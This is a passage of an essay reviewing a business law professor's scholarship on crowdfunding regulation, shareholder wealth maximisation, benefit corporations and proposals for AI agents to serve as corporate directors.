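This is a fair description, but it isn't clearly a fault. Someone who orders a scarf needs to receive it, while someone who buys a share of the profits needs honest accounts. It is harder to say whether the burden matches the risk, since a $10 profit share may be less risky for the funder than a $500 advance order. Heminway had already suggested an alternative in an earlier article, which was to simplify financial regulation and base it on the risks that products and firms pose, according to Crowdfund Insider's *What is a Security in the Crowdfunding Era?*

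### How the prediction turned out

The SEC approved its final rules, Regulation Crowdfunding, by three votes to one on 30 October 2015. It had received more than 480 comment letters, according to *Equity Crowdfunding Has Finally Arrived*, an account by the law firm Blank Rome. The agency accepted the consumer groups' position on the investor limits. The 5 per cent limit would apply if either income or net worth was below $100,000, and investors had to use the smaller of the two figures. But the agency also cut companies' costs by letting first-time issuers raising more than $500,000 provide reviewed accounts instead of audited ones.

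The SEC changed the limits again in November 2020. Since March 2021, investors have been able to calculate their limit from the larger of their annual income and net worth, though the 5 per cent limit still applies if either is below the threshold. Accredited investors no longer have a limit. The table applies each version of the limits to the two investors described above, assuming that neither is accredited and excluding the value of their homes from net worth.

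| Version of the rule | Income $60,000, net worth $150,000 | Income $25,000, net worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC proposal, 2013 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Final rules, from May 2016 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Amended rules, from March 2021 | $7,500 | $5,000 |

The present rule is one of two compromises that the Consumer Federation of America mentioned in 2014. The federation said $5,000 was far more than seemed appropriate for the retiree, but better than $10,000.

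The 2020 amendments also increased the amount a company could raise in 12 months from $1.07 million, the original cap adjusted for inflation, to $5 million. The SEC did this under its general power to grant exemptions, without new legislation. Heminway had thought it "uncertain, at best" whether the agency could override the Act in this way, and unlikely that it would try. She was right that the SEC was the better place to seek changes, but she underestimated how far it would go. The SEC also did the opposite of what she had proposed, raising the cap and keeping most of the protections.

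The market opened on 16 May 2016, and seventeen companies launched offerings that day, according to *Crowdfunding and the Not-So-Safe SAFE*, an article in the Virginia Law Review's online edition. Strictly Business Law Blog's *Thoughts on the Final Crowdfunding Regulations* predicted that activity would match or exceed that on sites like Kickstarter, although the same blog had said in 2012 that the Senate had effectively killed crowdfunding. Early results were poor, and in the Lewis & Clark Law Review, Won blamed the exemption's "anemic performance" on high costs, as Heminway would have expected, but also on a cap that was too low for start-ups.

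Huang and Ivanov (2025) give the SEC's figures up to the end of 2024 in *Analysis of Crowdfunding Under the JOBS Act*. In a little over eight and a half years, 7,134 companies started 8,492 offerings, not counting those they withdrew. Companies reported the amount raised for 3,869 of these offerings (about 46 per cent), which came to about $1.3 billion in total and an average of about $346,000, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Provides Analysis of Reg CF Crowdfunding Activity*. The other offerings presumably include some that failed and some that were still open.

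Thousands of companies have used the exemption, so Congress did not kill investment crowdfunding. Many of these companies are the small, young businesses the exemption was meant for. In recent SEC figures, the median amount raised was about $114,000, though Cohn had found it hard to imagine that anyone would bother with an offering of less than $250,000. More than half of the companies in those figures were under three years old.

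Heminway's expectation that most companies would raise money in other ways has proved much more accurate. *Public & Private Offerings* (2026), a summary of SEC statistics, counts 34,553 offerings in 2025 alone under Regulation D, the set of exemptions that includes Rule 506, about four times the total number of crowdfunded offerings through the end of 2024. Offerings advertised to the public but sold only to accredited investors recently raised about $24 billion in a year. Crowdfunding and two other exemptions for smaller offerings together raised about $1.7 billion.

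These totals can't show how much of the gap is due to the cost of the rules, because many Regulation D issuers are investment funds or large companies that would never have used crowdfunding to raise $100,000. The figures also leave out investors' returns, so they don't settle the Consumer Federation of America's objection.

The SEC has not adopted the small, cheap exemption that Heminway asked for. Its *Regulation Crypto Assets*, proposed in August 2026, applies some of the same ideas to a different market. Issuers of investment contracts involving crypto assets could raise up to $5 million over four years if they gave investors a narrative disclosure. Only those using a larger exemption would have to provide financial statements. The proposal would also exclude some crypto arrangements from the definition of an investment contract, much as Heminway suggested for unequity. But the $5 million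 limit averages $1.25 million a year, more than the cap she considered high in 2013.

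## Corporate governance, blogging and AI, 2013 to 2026

The entrepreneur who urged Heminway to write about crowdfunding in 2010 wanted to raise money for businesses with a social purpose. Founders of such businesses also have to choose a legal form, and may worry that an ordinary corporation would oblige them to put profit first. Heminway thinks directors of ordinary corporations have more freedom than that, and that a social enterprise doesn't usually need to become a benefit corporation.

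### Do directors have to maximise shareholder wealth?

The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and wanted to spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. It ordered Ford to pay a large dividend but let the expansion go ahead. Mitchell (2023), in *Shareholder Wealth Maximization*, argues that courts have never endorsed wealth maximisation as a norm and have used the language of profit to uphold managers' power to run companies as they like.

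In *Shareholder Wealth Maximization as a Function of Statutes*, Heminway (2017) treats whether directors must maximise shareholder wealth as a question about particular companies. The answer depends on the statutes and court decisions of the state where the company is incorporated, and on the company's own charter and bylaws, so it may differ between a private company in one state and a public company in another. She concludes that it would be "over-claiming" to say that state courts or state statutes had laid down a clear, enforceable duty to maximise shareholder wealth.

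Suppose the bicycle company from earlier pays its factory workers more than the market rate, and a shareholder sues. Under the business judgment rule, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith for the company's benefit. The directors can say that better pay keeps skilled workers from leaving, and the court won't work out whether lower wages would have made more money. So even if the directors have a duty to maximise profit, the shareholder can rarely enforce it.

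In *Toward a More Comprehensive Understanding of the Benefit Corporation* (2025), Heminway writes that, outside certain mergers and acquisitions, she would not tell a board that it had to maximise shareholder wealth in every decision. She accepts an exception for a sale of the company. Under *Revlon* (1986), directors who decide to sell control of a Delaware corporation for cash must seek the best price reasonably available. If one bidder offered $60 a share in cash and another offered $55 and a promise to keep the factory open, the directors would normally have to take the $60.

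Michael Dorff, a law professor who wrote a book on benefit corporations, reads the cases differently. He thinks *Revlon* and *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) make it quite clear that shareholders come first in ordinary Delaware corporations. In *eBay*, the company owned about 28 per cent of the classified advertising site craigslist. Craigslist's two founders adopted a plan to stop eBay from increasing its stake, and defended it as a way to protect the site's culture of public service. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the plan down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders.

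Law & Liberty's *The Future of Shareholder Wealth Maximization* also treats the duty as settled law. It considers the objection that most states, though not Delaware, have statutes that let boards consider employees, customers and other groups. On a broad reading of these statutes, directors may serve such groups even at the shareholders' expense. On a narrower reading, directors may do so in the short term if shareholders can expect to benefit eventually. On the narrowest reading, the statutes only restate the business judgment rule.

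Much of this disagreement depends on whether one looks at what courts say or at what they enforce. Directors rarely lose if they can give a plausible business reason for a generous decision, but they can lose, as craigslist's did, if they admit that they are putting something else ahead of the shareholders' financial interests. Heminway's advice is sound for most of what a board does, but Dorff has the better argument when founders want to say openly that profit comes second.

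### Is the benefit corporation necessary?

More than 30 states had authorized benefit corporations by 2018, when Heminway defended the traditional for-profit form in *Let's Not Give Up on Traditional For-Profit Corporations for Sustainable Social Enterprise*. The rules vary, but the directors of a benefit corporation generally must consider the public benefit as well as the shareholders, and the company must report on its performance. Tennessee's statute took effect in 2016.

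Scotblog's *Summary of Tennessee's For-Profit Benefit Corporation Statute* (2015) discusses whether a company needs the new form to consider public benefits. It acknowledges that opinions differ, but gives most weight to the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, who thought a company does need it.

Heminway's case against the benefit corporation is mainly about cost and uncertainty. Courts have long interpreted ordinary corporate law, so a lawyer can usually tell a client what it allows. A benefit corporation has to write extra reports and follow governance rules that courts have hardly tested. If directors of an ordinary corporation can already pursue a social purpose, its founders would not need to take on that added cost and uncertainty.

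She conceded that legislatures would have had no reason to create the new forms without a few court opinions, the clearest of which was *eBay*. But founders have to plan around those opinions. A benefit corporation's directors could defend a public-service culture in court without pretending that it was a plan to make money. They could also weigh the bicycle factory's jobs against the extra $5 a share. The founders of an ordinary corporation might get some of this protection by writing a social purpose into the charter, but it's uncertain how far courts would respect it.

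Heminway's 2025 essay is the foreword to a Southwestern Law Review symposium issue on Dorff's book. Dorff asks whether the benefit corporation is a reasonable form for entrepreneurs and investors, and whether it leads to an economy that works better for people and the planet. He is enthusiastic about the first question and more guarded about the second. Heminway, who calls herself "a bit of an odd choice" to introduce the issue, borrows the medical principle of doing no harm. She concludes that the form is not unreasonable, but she won't call it reasonable without qualification. She still recommends an ordinary for-profit or non-profit corporation.

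For a business that wants to advertise its social purpose, Heminway prefers B Corp certification, a label awarded by the non-profit B Lab, to benefit corporation status. But a corporation can't always choose certification alone, because B Lab has generally required corporations to adopt benefit corporation status where state law offers it. The online marketplace Etsy gave up its certification in 2017 instead of converting.

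Harwell Wells, another contributor to the symposium, defends benefit corporations on grounds that Heminway's argument doesn't really address. Like Heminway, Wells doubts that the law requires boards to put shareholders first, but he thinks that benefit corporation status constantly reminds managers what the company is for. That reminder could be useful even if ordinary corporate law would have allowed all the same decisions, though its effect is hard to measure. Neither Heminway nor Dorff is confident that benefit corporations do much good for the world as a whole.

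### When a benefit corporation sells shares to the public

In *Corporate Purpose and Litigation Risk in Publicly Held U.S. Benefit Corporations*, Heminway (2017) used a thought experiment to consider the lawsuits a benefit corporation might face if its shares traded publicly. Plaintiffs could claim that the company had acted outside its stated purpose (ultra vires), or bring similar claims created by statute. They could also accuse directors of breaching their fiduciary duties. Investors could sue under federal law for securities fraud or misstatements, which brought Heminway back to her earlier subject of disclosure.

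Laureate, a for-profit university operator with more than a million students, was the first benefit corporation to register for an initial public offering, according to *To B or not to B* (2017). Its shares began trading in early 2017.

For the 2025 symposium, James Park examined later court proceedings against public benefit corporations. He found allegations of material misrepresentation, which he traced to the same pressure to improve financial results that other public companies face. Heminway was therefore right to expect federal securities suits. But such suits are a risk of being a public company, and a social purpose doesn't seem to remove that risk or add much to it.

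Suits over the purpose itself may be harder to bring. Fisch and Solomon, two other business law professors, argue that public benefit corporations need more specific and enforceable statements of purpose, and will probably operate just like other public companies without them. If so, the form would do little for the public, but the companies would still bear the extra costs that Heminway objects to.

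A much larger test began in November 2026, when Anthropic, an AI company organised as a Delaware public benefit corporation, priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, according to a Financial Times headline listed by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's site on corporations and capital markets.

### The Business Law Prof Blog

Heminway also writes for a less specialised audience as an editor of the Business Law Prof Blog, where law professors comment on new cases, rules and research. The blog started with one editor, Dale Oesterle of Ohio State University. It belongs to a network of blogs with more than 100 editors, most of them law professors.

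She probably joined the blog in the mid-2010s. Justia's *June 2014 Business Law Top Blawgs* (2014), a ranking of legal blogs, lists six editors without her, though Justia did not always update these lists promptly. In December 2017 her friend at Kentucky Business Entity Law mentioned that she regularly published on a blog, and Justia's *October 2022 Business Law Top Blawgs* (2022) includes her. The network's page, by Caron, still lists her with ten others, but some of its affiliations are out of date, so it is only weak evidence that she remains active.

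The blog itself was still active in November 2026, when the CLS Blue Sky Blog linked to its posts on the risks facing Nvidia's board, companies that move their legal home out of Delaware, and how a court ruling on climate disclosure fits with securities law. The blog has several authors, so these topics don't necessarily reflect Heminway's own interests.

The editors also present research at Connecting the Threads, a symposium that began at Tennessee in 2017. The law school's business law journal, Transactions, publishes papers from the symposium. It also published Heminway's *Lawyering for Social Enterprise* (2019), about lawyers who advise founders on the choice of form. She argues that, besides knowing the rules, these lawyers have to explain the alternatives clearly and use judgment that comes from experience.

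### Could an AI be a director?

In May 2026 the Tennessee Bar Association offered a session with Heminway on drafting contracts with AI. On 27 October she published *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship. In it she recommends *Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024), which proposes that AI agents could serve as independent directors.

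An independent director has no ties that might distort their judgment of the company's managers. Boards need such directors because managers may use the company's money for their own benefit. The resulting losses, plus the expense of preventing them, are called agency costs. But independent directors are often friends of the chief executive or owe their seats to management. Li thinks term limits, outside audits and other conventional reforms have not solved this problem, and that an AI agent might do better because it has no friendships or career to protect.

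Li proposes that a company train an AI agent on past business decisions and give it a seat on the board. Li calls this agent an artificial fiduciary and describes its role as "between a human fiduciary and a tool". It would have structured ways to contribute to discussions, and AI agents would always be a minority of the board. The idea builds on earlier work by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, who suggested that corporations could hire a firm to provide board services instead of electing individuals.

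This would require several changes to the law. Delaware, like many other states, requires every director to be a natural person. Li would remove that requirement but set a minimum number of human directors. Legislators would also have to set the agents' terms of office, contract renewal rules and voting rights. Shareholders would get a statutory right to sue an artificial fiduciary.

AI agents could decide some votes even if they were a minority of the board. On a board of seven people and two AI agents, for example, the people might vote four to three in favour of buying a business from the chief executive's friend. If both agents voted against, the board would reject the purchase by five to four. Li might want exactly that from an independent director, but the quality of the agents' judgment would then matter a great deal.

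Fiduciary duties would also need to be redefined, since they assume a person who can be careless or disloyal. For the duty of care, Li looks at the quality of the training data, the care and diversity of the people who enter it, and how the board selects and evaluates the agent. The agent's outputs would have to meet established standards of conduct. Loyalty would depend on varied data and on the impartiality of the programmers and whoever hires them, and the agent would have to keep the company's secrets.

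Heminway goes through the objections that Li anticipates:

- Biased data or programming could produce biased decisions, and the appearance of objectivity could hide this.
- Directors might not understand how the agent reaches its conclusions, which is known as the black box problem.
- Human directors might defer to it too readily.
- The board could lose emotion, moral judgment and a long-term view.
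- Courts might mishandle the agent's decisions, for example by applying the business judgment rule to them.
- The company might spend money on a system it doesn't need.

Li responds with specific technologies and board procedures that could reduce these problems, and considers keeping a "human in the loop", a person who can supervise the agent or step in.

Such measures could reduce bias or excessive deference, but they are less helpful for accountability. Lawsuits discourage human directors from misconduct partly because directors have money and reputations to lose. An AI agent has no money of its own, so someone else would have to pay, such as the company that built it or an insurer. Holding the builder liable for every bad result would make the product very expensive, but if nobody were liable, shareholders' right to sue would be worth very little.

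In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee argues that the idea of an AI manager is "a nonstarter" if the AI can't fulfil the core duties that the law imposes on managers. He thinks nothing should run a firm unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it accountable.

A critique published in May by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) raises a different problem for Li's assumption about independence. It criticises how Delaware courts decide whether directors are independent. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, the Court of Chancery relied on family holidays and very large shared investments to find that Tesla directors were not independent of Elon Musk. In an earlier case, *Beam v. Stewart*, a shareholder sued Martha Stewart and directors of her company over Stewart's conduct, including the ImClone sale. The court held that an ordinary social friendship was not enough to undermine a director's independence. A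 later court applied the same approach to a $300 million acquisition that favoured a founder's close friend.

According to the critique, judges' discretion holds this body of law together, and Li's proposal exposes the contradiction in it. An AI agent would easily pass a test based on holidays and friendships, but it might still not be independent in any useful sense, because the chief executive might have chosen the supplier, approved its training data or decided whether to renew its contract. Courts would need to examine those relationships instead.

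Heminway admires Li's article but isn't persuaded by its main proposal. She would not hire a firm to build an AI colleague, or even raise the idea with the boards she serves on or advises. She thinks too many questions remain unanswered for artificial fiduciaries to become a reality yet. Still, she considers the article a foundational contribution to a new area of research, and thinks its concerns are useful to people working on a more ambitious plan in Delaware.

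That plan is for an Artificial Intelligence Company, a new legal entity that AI would direct in place of human agents. Heminway reports that Delaware had recently announced it would pursue legislation to recognise this form, and that the effort was still under way when her review went to press. The plan would go much further than Li's proposal, in which human directors could outvote the AI agents. Rhee's condition would be especially hard to meet in a company with no human directors to hold responsible.

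Heminway ends by asking how different Li's proposal is from what directors already do when they use public AI tools that aren't customised for their boards. The formal difference is large, because a director who asks a chatbot about a merger still casts the vote and owes the fiduciary duties, whereas Li's agent would have its own vote. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on suitable experts, but the statute refers to persons, so a director who relied on a chatbot might not get that protection.

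In practice the difference could be much smaller. If most of a board asked the same chatbot about a merger and followed its answer, the chatbot would have more influence than one of Li's agents with a single vote. The other directors might not know their colleagues had consulted it. The board wouldn't have chosen the chatbot's training data or tested its advice, and a director who pasted in board papers might disclose confidential information. Li's safeguards could therefore be useful for AI tools that directors already consult, even if no company ever gives an AI agent a seat.
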